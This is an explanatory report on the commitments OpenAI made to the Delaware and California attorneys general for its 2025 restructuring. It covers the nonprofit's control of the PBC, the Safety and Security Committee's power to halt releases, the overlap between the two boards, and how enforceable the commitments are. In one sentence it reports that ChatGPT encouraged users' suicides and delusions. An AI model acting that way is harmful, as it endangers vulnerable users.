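# The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization, and how firmly they bind

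## What OpenAI changed in 2025 and why two attorneys general had a say

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and a nonprofit still heads it. On October 28, 2025, it completed a recapitalization that turned the for-profit business under that nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC (the PBC). The PBC has ordinary shares, and its directors must weigh a stated public benefit as well as stockholders' interests. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., changed its name to OpenAI Foundation.

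The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop the recapitalization. They chose not to, and in return OpenAI made about twenty commitments on the nonprofit's control of the PBC, safety oversight and later changes to the arrangement. California's Rob Bonta recorded them in a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the nonprofit, and Delaware's Kathy Jennings in a Statement of No Objection. OpenAI had made similar promises in its own corporate documents and undid some of the most important ones in 2025, so it is an open question whether promises to regulators will bind it more firmly.

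### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit to keep investors' interests out of the research. Its first certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a corporation, dedicated all of its property "irrevocably" to its charitable purposes and barred private persons from profiting from it, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Donors gave about $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024). But by 2019 OpenAI's leaders thought they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

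No donor was going to supply that, so OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could share in its profits only up to a cap, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Under the subsidiary's operating agreement, the duty to the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". That rule applied to the people running the business as well as to the nonprofit's directors.

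Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that these arrangements would keep the company on course. He testified that the profit cap rested on "binding legal commitments". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), written by critics of the later plan, quotes this testimony.

Six months after that testimony, the nonprofit's board used its power to fire Altman. Almost all the employees backed him, he soon returned, and directors who had opposed him left. The San Francisco Foundation and its allies took the episode as proof that the board could not exercise its formal control. OpenAI's lawyers argued the opposite, citing the five independent directors who joined in the following months. Investors reportedly balked at nonprofit control after the firing.

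### Why a charity answers to an attorney general

Stockholders can sue a company's directors for neglecting their interests, but a charity has no stockholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous and loosely defined to sue for themselves. The law therefore has a public official represent them, who in Delaware is the attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

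An attorney general can sue to block a restructuring like OpenAI's without having to establish standing, the legal right to bring such a case. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money, sued to block the restructuring, but it was doubtful whether he had standing. The judge made clear that she could have blocked the deal if he did, according to Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter on the AI industry.

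Delaware could claim authority over OpenAI because its founders incorporated there, so Delaware law sets the duties of the nonprofit's directors. The leading case, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), put on those who control a charity "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". California could claim authority because OpenAI has its headquarters and charitable assets in the state, and California's charity-supervision act covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there. OpenAI's lawyers avoided arguing this point during negotiations, and the nonprofit eventually signed an MOU with the California Attorney General (2025) whose opening recitals list it among the charities the act covers.

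This kind of supervision extends only to the charity's directors. The directors of a Delaware PBC owe no duty that the public can enforce, and only stockholders can sue them over how they balance profit and public benefit. Lovely reported in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that, as of May 2025, legal scholars could not find a case in which anyone had enforced a PBC's public benefit. If the nonprofit gave up control of OpenAI's business, the attorneys general would lose their ability to supervise that business through the nonprofit, which explains much of what the two offices fought for.

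### From the first plan to the non-objections

News that OpenAI planned to do this came out in September 2024. Jennings opened her review on October 9 and later hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. On December 6 one of Bonta's deputies wrote to OpenAI, citing the clause that dedicated its assets to charity and asking what they were worth and how the company planned to transfer them, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*.

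OpenAI published its plan on December 27. A new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors wanted conventional equity at the scale of funding it now needed, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. Not For Private Gain, a group of former employees, law professors and AI researchers, answered that the board could already consider investors' interests when doing so served the mission, but could not favor them at the mission's expense. The group suspected that OpenAI wanted to remove that limit.

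On April 9, 2025, a coalition of about 60 California nonprofits and labor groups filed a petition asking Bonta to sue. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) explained that this formal step would oblige his office to respond. The petitioners conceded that the 2019 structure had been technically acceptable because the nonprofit kept control of what it transferred. Without that control, they argued, the assets would pass into private hands. They wanted the restructuring halted, the assets fully valued, and those assets transferred to a charity independent of OpenAI, on the model of the health-insurer conversions of the 1990s. Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit, and his office did not see how it served the state's public interest, Tong reported for Reuters on April 15 in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against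 OpenAI*.

Not For Private Gain, a letter sent to both attorneys general the same month, focused less on money. It argued that even a fair price would be inadequate, because no sum could buy back the influence over AGI that the nonprofit already had. It compared the nonprofit to a charity for safe nuclear technology that sells its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

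On May 5 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Ten days later its lawyers replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the recapitalization was "not a sale or a conversion", so the petitioners were asking Bonta to stop something nobody was planning. They said that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its equity in the subsidiary, and that no one had diverted them. They also said that the nonprofit had transferred assets in 2019 at fair market value, based on an independent valuation, and that the health-insurer precedents relied on a California statute about health facilities.

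Some of this was fair. The complaint about a plan that did not exist was less so, because the petition described OpenAI's published plan as it stood in April. The lawyers also conceded that Delaware law would require the PBC's directors to balance the mission against the interests of stockholders and other people the company affects. The old operating agreement had put the mission first. So the nonprofit would keep control of the company, but the company's directors would have a weaker duty to the mission. SoftBank, the Japanese investor leading OpenAI's latest funding round, seemed untroubled by the May announcement. Its finance chief said that from SoftBank's point of view "nothing has really changed".

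The two offices spent the following months negotiating the details. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged users' suicides and delusions, they wrote jointly to OpenAI's board that OpenAI's charitable mission included deploying AI safely and that they would enforce it. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13. The MOU is dated October 27. Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI closed the deal within hours.

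### The new structure and the end of the profit cap

After the recapitalization, the nonprofit held about 26% of the PBC's equity, worth roughly $130 billion at a valuation of some $500 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit can choose the PBC's board, which a 26% holder normally could not do, because it also holds the Class N stock, a separate class of shares with the sole right to appoint directors. The table draws on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

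| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Direct control of management | None beyond a minority stockholder's vote | Appointment of PBC directors; approval rights on safety and security |
| Mission and profit | Mission first | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security; balance elsewhere |
| Investors' returns | Capped | No mention of a cap | Uncapped |
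| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, plus a warrant |

The profit cap was the largest thing the recapitalization removed, and neither attorney general required OpenAI to keep it. Altman said in May that a cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a field of many strong companies. OpenAI's lawyers also told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because the structure lacked conventional equity. Lovely noted that this was hard to reconcile with an earlier Bloomberg report of an oversubscribed funding round. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubted that a cap of 100 times the money invested had hindered fundraising.

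Whether the nonprofit gained or lost by the exchange depends on how well OpenAI does. If OpenAI is moderately successful, the nonprofit is clearly better off with a 26% stake than with about 2% of profits below the caps. If OpenAI is extremely successful, the case the caps were made for, the nonprofit is worse off, because it would have received all further profit once investors reached their limits. Its share of that profit is now 26%, and will be less if new share issues dilute its holding. The warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, makes up part of the difference, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers.

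The extreme case may not be remote. According to the San Francisco Foundation, Microsoft's cap was apparently $92 billion on a $13 billion investment. Fortune reported that Microsoft's new stake was worth around $135 billion on the day the deal closed. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a lifetime limit on payouts and the second is a market valuation, but it suggests that investors had good reason to want the caps removed.

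### What the two offices could bargain with

In the documents, Bonta agreed not to object to the deal, and his office told Fortune it would "not be in court opposing" the plan. That is narrower than the approval that press reports often said the deal needed from the attorneys general. They had bargaining power because each could otherwise have sued.

Even if such a suit failed, a few months of litigation could have cost OpenAI tens of billions of dollars. Fortune reported in April that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to collect all of a $40 billion round led by SoftBank. In October, $22.5 billion of SoftBank's money still depended on completion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). An earlier round of $6.6 billion would turn into debt if OpenAI failed to convert within two years.

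Bonta also faced pressure from OpenAI, whose executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it did not get its way. But Altman said after the deal that he had assured Bonta the company would make no such threat. The first numbered paragraph of the MOU keeps both headquarters in the state. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, acknowledged that the company had made "several changes" as a result of the talks.

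The deadlines gave the two offices this power only until the deal closed. After that, OpenAI had its money and its new shares, and an attorney general who objected to its conduct would have to prove a breach instead of delaying the deal.

### Two kinds of promise and five tests

The profit cap and the mission-first rule of 2019 were only internal terms, meaning promises in a company's own documents, such as its certificate, its bylaws or its agreements with investors. The commitments of October 2025 are regulator-held conditions, meaning promises OpenAI made to a public official in exchange for that official not opposing the transaction. A promise can be both, as with the rule that PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues, which is in the PBC's certificate and which OpenAI also gave to both attorneys general.

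Five tests help measure how firmly a promise of either kind binds: who can change it, how exact it is, who can see whether OpenAI keeps it, who can enforce it, and what remedy follows a breach. The profit cap did poorly on most of them. The nonprofit's board and the investors could together remove it, and the investors stood to gain from its removal. The cap was exact for the first investors, at 100 times their money, but OpenAI never disclosed the details of the caps in force by 2025, so no outsider could work out what the nonprofit was giving up. The nonprofit had the right to insist on the cap, but its board had proposed dropping it. That left the attorneys general, who could have argued in court that the board was giving away a charitable asset. The petitioners had named the remedies they wanted, but neither attorney general sued, and no court ruled on whether the public was owed more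 than 26%.

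## The two agreements and where each promise is written

OpenAI's commitments to Attorney General Bonta are in an agreement that a lawyer for the nonprofit signed, while those that Attorney General Jennings relied on are listed in a statement her own office issued.

### What California and the nonprofit signed

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has 28 paragraphs. The first 21 contain the commitments. The Attorney General agrees in paragraph 22 not to object to the recapitalization, and the last six paragraphs cover matters such as disputes and termination. The memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent.

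The commitments come under the heading "Representations", which is immediately followed by the words "It is therefore agreed". In contract law, a representation is a statement of fact that one side makes for the other to rely on, and a covenant is a promise to do something. The list contains both. Paragraph 8 states as fact that the PBC's certificate "contains" a certain rule, while paragraph 17 promises that the PBC "will provide" public reports. OpenAI breaches a contract if it breaks a promise, whereas a false statement of fact would mean that Bonta gave his non-objection on bad information.

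OpenAI could argue that the whole list only describes how the company would look on closing day, since Bonta's stated understanding was that the representations "will be implemented as part of the Recapitalization". That argument seems weak because the list includes annual reports and a director due within a year, which both come after closing. The agreement also has a termination clause, which it would hardly need if every term were fulfilled at closing.

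In paragraph 22 of the MOU, Bonta agreed not to object in reliance on what OpenAI had told him, including that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view". His agreement was conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts. The MOU therefore records OpenAI's assurance that the 26% stake was adequate, but no finding by Bonta that it was.

The MOU makes the California attorney general's authority over the nonprofit, which is incorporated in Delaware, harder to contest. In paragraph 6 the nonprofit accepts that it "operates and holds charitable assets in California". In May, OpenAI (2025) had not answered the petitioners' argument about the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that the law of a corporation's home state governs its dealings with its own directors. Elsewhere, though, the MOU keeps the directors' duties under Delaware law.

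### The PBC did not sign

The MOU defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit "together with its subsidiaries", but its only parties are Bonta and the nonprofit. Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, LLC, signed "on behalf of OpenAI, Inc.", so a lawyer from the business signed for the charity that oversees it. This is not irregular, and both signers vouched for their authority. But the nonprofit had few people of its own who could have signed. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that it made its first full-time hires only in March 2026.

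The PBC is not a party to the MOU, possibly because OpenAI filed the PBC's certificate on October 28, the day after the MOU's date. The MOU has no clause that would let the PBC join later.

Many of the commitments require actions that only the PBC can take, such as publishing its annual report. If the PBC fails to publish one, Bonta's most direct contract claim is against the nonprofit, for not bringing about what it promised. This limitation matters less because the nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can tell them to comply or replace them. Bonta could also argue that the word "subsidiaries" includes the PBC. The MOU doesn't define the word, and the nonprofit owns only about a quarter of the PBC, whereas a parent company usually owns most of a subsidiary. He would answer that the test is control, which the nonprofit keeps under paragraph 2. OpenAI could cite paragraph 23, which confines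 the terms to the parties.

### Delaware's Statement of No Objection

The Delaware Department of Justice says Jennings secured her list of commitments "as a condition" of issuing the Statement. Its announcement does not mention OpenAI signing anything. Others have described the document in stronger terms. The Delaware Governor's Office called it a settlement in the title of *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025), and Not For Private Gain at first called both states' documents memoranda of understanding.

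A settlement is an agreement between two sides to end a dispute. A statement of no objection is closer to a letter in which a regulator explains why she will not act and what she is assuming. Without OpenAI's signature on the Statement, Jennings would find it harder than Bonta to sue for breach of contract. She would have to rely more on charity law and on what OpenAI told her to obtain the Statement. Her general power over Delaware charities does not depend on the document.

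The two lists are nearly the same in content. Not For Private Gain paired them paragraph by paragraph, and 19 of California's 21 paragraphs have a Delaware counterpart. The other two concern the California headquarters and the nonprofit's charitable assets in California. Both states require advance notice of certain changes, but only California's notice clause covers a move of headquarters. Jennings had no obvious reason to seek these California-specific terms for Delaware.

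Jennings announced that the PBC would be "using the principles" in OpenAI's published Charter, and a lawyer in her office told the Financial Times that it was "one of the key concessions that we got". Paragraph 4 of the MOU also describes the Charter as the principles the PBC will use, but the only definite act it requires is to "publish" them. On a strict reading, OpenAI could keep that promise just by leaving the Charter on its website.

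### What a court order would have added

No judge approved either document. An attorney general can instead seek a consent judgment, in which the state files a complaint, the two sides agree on terms, and a judge signs those terms as a court order. A company that breaks the order can be held in contempt, and the state can go back to the same judge for fines or further orders. The company also needs the judge's permission to change the terms.

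To enforce the MOU, Bonta or a successor would have to sue, persuade a judge that the paragraph in question is an enforceable promise, and prove that OpenAI broke it. The attorney general and the nonprofit can also agree to end the MOU without a judge's approval, which they would need to dissolve a consent judgment. The MOU's survival therefore depends partly on who holds Bonta's office.

Still, a consent judgment would have had drawbacks for Bonta. It would have required a lawsuit while OpenAI faced deadlines from its investors, and companies that accept such judgments usually want the state to drop related claims. In the agreement he made instead, Bonta gave up only his objection to the recapitalization and reserved his other rights.

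### One power and the documents behind it

Several paragraphs of the MOU refer to other documents for their operative terms. One such paragraph covers the power of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, to halt the release of an AI model.

The oldest document behind this power is a board resolution from September 15, 2024, when the nonprofit still controlled the business directly. The nonprofit's directors set out the SSC's authority in a unanimous written consent, which lets a board act without meeting if every director agrees. Paragraph 9 of the MOU quotes one phrase from it, "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices", in reference to the nonprofit and the companies it controls. OpenAI has not published the rest. A resolution alone gives little protection, because a board can normally replace it with another.

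The nonprofit's board also cannot use a resolution to give orders to the PBC, which is a separate corporation with its own directors. Paragraph 9 therefore calls for a contract in which the PBC grants the SSC an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice" before the deal. If the PBC ignored the committee, the nonprofit could sue under that contract. Bonta is entitled to prompt copies of the contract and any material amendment, but the paragraph gives him no right to refuse an amendment. The nonprofit and the PBC would have to agree on any amendment, and they share nearly all their directors. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract by September 2026.

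Article III of the PBC's certificate adds the mission-only rule for safety and security issues and also covers the SSC's decisions. Not For Private Gain cites the certificate for several of the nonprofit's rights, but it cites only the two agreements for the power to halt a release. That power would be more secure in the certificate than in a contract. Anyone can read the certificate, since Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* made a copy available when the deal closed. A court can set aside corporate acts that violate it, and the PBC cannot amend Article III without the nonprofit's written approval.

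Finally, OpenAI repeats the commitment to the attorneys general in the two agreements. Under paragraph 11 of the MOU, the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI's boards cannot change that sentence on their own. But in the next sentence, the nonprofit promises advance notice of "any material changes to the SSC's authority". OpenAI could read this as permission to make any change once it has told Bonta. He could reply that the notice provision covers only changes that leave the halting power in place. His reading is better, because under OpenAI's reading the promise that the authority "will continue" would mean almost nothing.

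Other promises have weaker legal backing. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. Both agreements refer to the Charter, but the certificate does not contain this pledge, and Not For Private Gain concluded that the pledge would have to be in the certificate to bind the PBC legally. The MOU cites the Charter by web address without reproducing its text, so OpenAI and Bonta could disagree about whether a later edit to the page changes what the PBC promised.

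### How exact the commitments are

The table sorts the 21 commitments by how easily someone with all the facts could tell whether OpenAI had kept them. The numbers refer to paragraphs in the MOU and, where there is a match, in Delaware's Statement.

| Commitment | California | Delaware | What makes it exact or open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkable facts** | | | |
| Both headquarters in California | 1 | none | A place, but subject to directors' duties |
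| Nonprofit alone appoints PBC directors | 2 | 1 | A legal right, while it holds Class N stock |
| PBC and nonprofit share one mission | 3 | 2 | Two texts to compare |
| PBC publishes the OpenAI Charter | 4 | 3 | A web page |
| Nonprofit approves certain PBC actions in writing | 7 | 5 | Six listed kinds of action |
| SSC chair stays off the PBC board | 10 | 8 | A list of directors |
| Second nonprofit-only director | 14 | 12 | A number and a one-year deadline |
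| Meetings with the attorney general | 18 | 16 | Twice a year for the nonprofit, quarterly for the PBC |
| Notice before major changes | 19 | 17 | 21 days |
| Training for directors on both boards | 21 | 19 | Once a year |
| **Facts that turn on an undefined term** | | | |
| Mission-only rule in the certificate | 8 | 6 | "Safety and security issues" |
| SSC oversight and approval right | 9 | 7 | "Current practice" before the deal |
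| SSC can halt releases | 11 | 9 | No rule on when it should |
| Free staff and services for the nonprofit | 13 | 11 | What it "reasonably requires" |
| Majority of independent PBC directors | 15 | 13 | The PBC board judges independence |
| Governance policies and three PBC committees | 16 | 14 | Committees are countable; policies need only be "robust" |
| Public report on the mission | 17 | 15 | Yearly, but must "demonstrate" progress |
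| Experts for the attorney general at the nonprofit's cost | 20 | 18 | "Reasonable" costs |
| **Open wording** | | | |
| Nonprofit directors' duties | 5 | 4 | Largely restates Delaware law |
| Charitable purpose and California assets | 6 | none | "Carry out its charitable purpose" |
| Protection of teens and others | 12 | 10 | "Continue to undertake measures" |

Most of the exact commitments specify who sits on which board, who must approve or be told of something, and by when. None of the 21 sets a level of risk that a model may not exceed or a test that it must pass before release. The attorneys general settled who would decide on safety and which interests those people could weigh, and left the decisions to them. That may have been sensible, since any technical standard written in 2025 would have become outdated quickly. But it means that a great deal depends on how the phrase "safety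 and security issues" is interpreted. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought OpenAI might try to exclude pricing, partnerships and the timing of releases from it.

Even the exact commitments are qualified. The nonprofit keeps its right to appoint PBC directors and its six approval rights only while it holds the Class N stock, and under paragraph 2 its own board decides whether to give up that stock.

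### Keeping the headquarters in California

Six of the nine introductory recitals before the headquarters commitment are about jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's attachment to California. According to one, the PBC "will continue to increase its hiring" there. Bonta probably could not enforce that sentence, because recitals normally explain a contract without adding obligations to it. Paragraph 1 doesn't commit OpenAI to growth either, stating only that the company "is now able to expand its footprint".

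The promise about the headquarters themselves is "subject to" the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' fiduciary duties of loyalty and care under Delaware law. The nonprofit's directors owe those duties to the mission. The PBC's directors must balance the mission against other interests, and Delaware's statute protects them if their balancing decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it. A Delaware court has applied that protection, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

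How firmly the promise binds OpenAI depends on whether "subject to" excuses a move only when the directors' duties require one or whenever they permit one, and the MOU does not specify which. Under the first reading, OpenAI is fairly firmly bound to stay in California, because those duties will seldom require a particular location. Under the second, a careful board with a plausible business case could leave. The MOU also does not define "headquarters", so OpenAI could keep a head office in San Francisco and move much of its staff elsewhere.

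The notice clause also has a gap. The nonprofit must tell Bonta 21 days before "consenting to" a move of either headquarters. But paragraph 7 lists six kinds of action that require the nonprofit's consent, and moving the PBC's headquarters is not one of them. If the PBC's board moved its headquarters without asking the nonprofit, it could argue that no notice was due because the nonprofit had not consented to anything. None of this has been tested. OpenAI still had its headquarters in San Francisco in September 2026, and Not For Private Gain rated it compliant.

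### Protecting teenagers

The two attorneys general's joint letter of September 2025 raised "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teens, as WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reported. Seven weeks later they obtained one sentence on this, which says that OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". It includes no specific measure, such as age checks or parental controls, and no deadline or way of judging results. Jennings left it out of the eight points in her announcement of the deal. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) hoped that OpenAI was going to do that much anyway.

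OpenAI had already introduced parental controls on September 29, 2025, four weeks before the date on the MOU, so it could plausibly claim to "continue" just by maintaining them. It went further in August 2026 with a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Not For Private Gain still rated OpenAI only "partially compliant", because child-safety experts doubted that its protections were adequate and Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June 2026 over deceptive practices and harm to Floridians. Those may be good reasons to think ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers, but they are weaker evidence of a breach, because paragraph 12 requires measures without requiring them to be adequate.

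An attorney general who wanted to act on harm to teenagers would probably do better with the September letter's argument that OpenAI's charitable mission itself requires it to deploy AI safely. That duty is no more precise than paragraph 12, but OpenAI could not satisfy it just by pointing to measures it had taken.

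## The nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the company's directors

Because the PBC did not sign the MOU, the nonprofit has to make the company keep OpenAI's promises, mainly through its power to choose the PBC's directors.

### How the nonprofit's vote reaches the company

The nonprofit's board elects the PBC's directors by voting the nonprofit's Class N stock. No other stockholder has a vote in the election, so the board's candidates always win. The PBC's directors hire the chief executive, approve major decisions and oversee the managers who run OpenAI day to day.

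Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit's board controlled the business directly. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against OpenAI's first plan, called this "total control" in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded a week after the deal closed. The nonprofit now has direct power mainly over safety and security, through the SSC, and over the few actions that need its written approval. On everything else, it must act through the directors it appoints.

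The power to replace directors is a clumsy way to settle a single decision. If the nonprofit's directors believed that a large commercial contract would harm the mission, for reasons unrelated to safety, they could tell the PBC's directors so and replace those who went ahead anyway, but they could not cancel the contract themselves. Any replacements would also have to weigh stockholders' interests against the mission, as every PBC director must. The power works better for a lasting disagreement about the company's direction, where the nonprofit has time to change the board.

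### Who else can remove a director

Paragraph 2 of the MOU with the California Attorney General gives the nonprofit's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint PBC directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice made the same distinction in its summary of the commitments.

The missing word matters because the PBC's certificate also gives other stockholders a way to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites Article V of the certificate, stockholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI says on its website that the nonprofit "can replace directors at any time", which is true but omits the investors' power to remove them.

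Investors would find it hard to remove a director. If all shares count equally in a removal vote and the nonprofit votes the 26% it held at closing against removal, the other holders need about 90% of their own shares to reach two-thirds of the total, which they cannot do without Microsoft. The nonprofit's board, by comparison, can remove a director with a vote at one of its own meetings.

The other shareholders need a smaller majority among themselves as OpenAI issues new shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Not For Private Gain calculated that the nonprofit's stake would fall to 22.3% if all of that money bought new shares. The other shareholders would then need the votes of about 86% of their shares. A stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner, would probably lower that percentage again.

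Investors who won such votes would still not gain control of the board. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors a year, so removing a majority would take more than a year. The nonprofit would choose every replacement, and nothing in the MOU stops it from reappointing a director the investors had just removed.

Not For Private Gain warns that investors could remove directors who seem too devoted to the mission. That risk looks minor with the present shareholdings. A more realistic risk is that a director who expects a fight with Microsoft and other large shareholders becomes more careful about provoking them.

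The limit of one-third a year is in the certificate, but the MOU does not mention it. If the PBC dropped the limit and let investors remove the whole board at once, the nonprofit would still have the sole power to appoint and a power to remove, as paragraph 2 requires. To object, Bonta would have to argue that the nonprofit no longer had the "control and oversight" promised in the same paragraph. The nonprofit could probably refuse to approve such a change, but only if its own directors wanted to.

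### Nearly the same people on both boards

When the deal closed, eight people sat on the nonprofit's board, and seven of them also sat on the PBC's. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the SSC, and the agreements keep him off the PBC's board. In July 2026 two more people joined both boards. By early September, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors were also PBC directors.

Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

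| Director, early September 2026 | Boards | Tie counted by Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Both | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Both | Has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Adam D'Angelo | Both | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
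| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Both | Runs the digital bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Both | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Both | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Both | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Both | None |
| Zico Kolter | Nonprofit only | None |

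Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A bank that buys OpenAI's software doesn't obviously gain when OpenAI puts profit ahead of its mission. Taylor's position is more awkward, because Sierra builds its products with OpenAI's models and could lose business if OpenAI held back a new one. Ogunlesi's firm profits from demand for data centers, which would fall if AI companies slowed down.

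OpenAI says the two boards overlap "to avoid fragmented governance" and to help the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit. Two boards with different members could spend months fighting over one company, and directors who saw the business only from outside would know less about the people they were supposed to judge.

But the nonprofit most needs its power over the PBC's board when the two boards disagree, and boards with the same members are unlikely to disagree. In early September, replacing PBC directors would have taken a majority of six votes on the nonprofit's board, at least five of them from people who were PBC directors themselves. The MOU requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but does not require directors to abstain from votes on their own seats. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policy.

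A director who sits on both boards also has two sets of duties. Desmond-Hellmann, for example, must act for the mission at a nonprofit board meeting, but at a PBC meeting about prices or partnerships she must balance the mission against what stockholders want. Not For Private Gain doubted that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles separate. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told reporters, "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here" (San Jose Inside, *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*). The reporters asked OpenAI what safeguards would preserve the nonprofit's independence and got no reply.

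### The second seat outside the company

Paragraph 14 of the MOU addresses the overlap most directly. By October 28, 2026, a year after the recapitalization, at least one director besides the SSC's chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

Its first new directors did not help it meet that deadline. On July 21, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Vélez and Vince would join both boards. Taylor praised their record in financial services and said their experience would be invaluable "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world". The announcement also mentioned their philanthropy, but not AI safety oversight. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read the choice as preparation for a stock market listing. That seems plausible, since experience running large financial companies is more useful to a business seeking public investors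 than to a charity overseeing that business.

On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He would attend PBC board meetings only as a nonvoting observer. He and Kolter are therefore the two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI met the deadline seven weeks early. The announcement connected his appointment with the commitments to the two attorneys general, though neither appears to have confirmed publicly that the appointment satisfies paragraph 14.

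One possible objection is that paragraph 14 calls for "at least one current NFP director", which could mean someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025. OpenAI seems to have had that in mind at first, because its website said a second director would "transition" to serving only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was new, and the announcement did not mention any PBC director giving up a seat.

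An attorney general would gain little by pressing this point. As Jennings summarizes the commitment, the nonprofit only needs two directors who are not on the PBC's board. Not For Private Gain had itself urged OpenAI to fill the seat with a new, independent person. A newcomer is also likely to be more detached from the PBC than someone who has just left its board.

Christiano has stronger credentials for the job than critics might have expected. He works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and led OpenAI's research on it from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government on testing advanced AI models. He still advises the government but will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In November 2025 Whitmer had said this appointment would be worth watching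 to see whether OpenAI picked a real AI safety expert or a "shill".

Christiano (2026) wrote candidly about OpenAI and the wider industry in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI to an acceptable level. His rough personal estimates of that risk were 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

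Unless someone else has left, the nonprofit now has eleven directors, and a majority is still six. To form a majority, Christiano and Kolter would need four votes from colleagues who also sit on the PBC's board. Kolter alone would also have needed four in October 2025, when the board had eight members and a majority was five. The additions in July raised that number to five, and Christiano's appointment brought it back to four.

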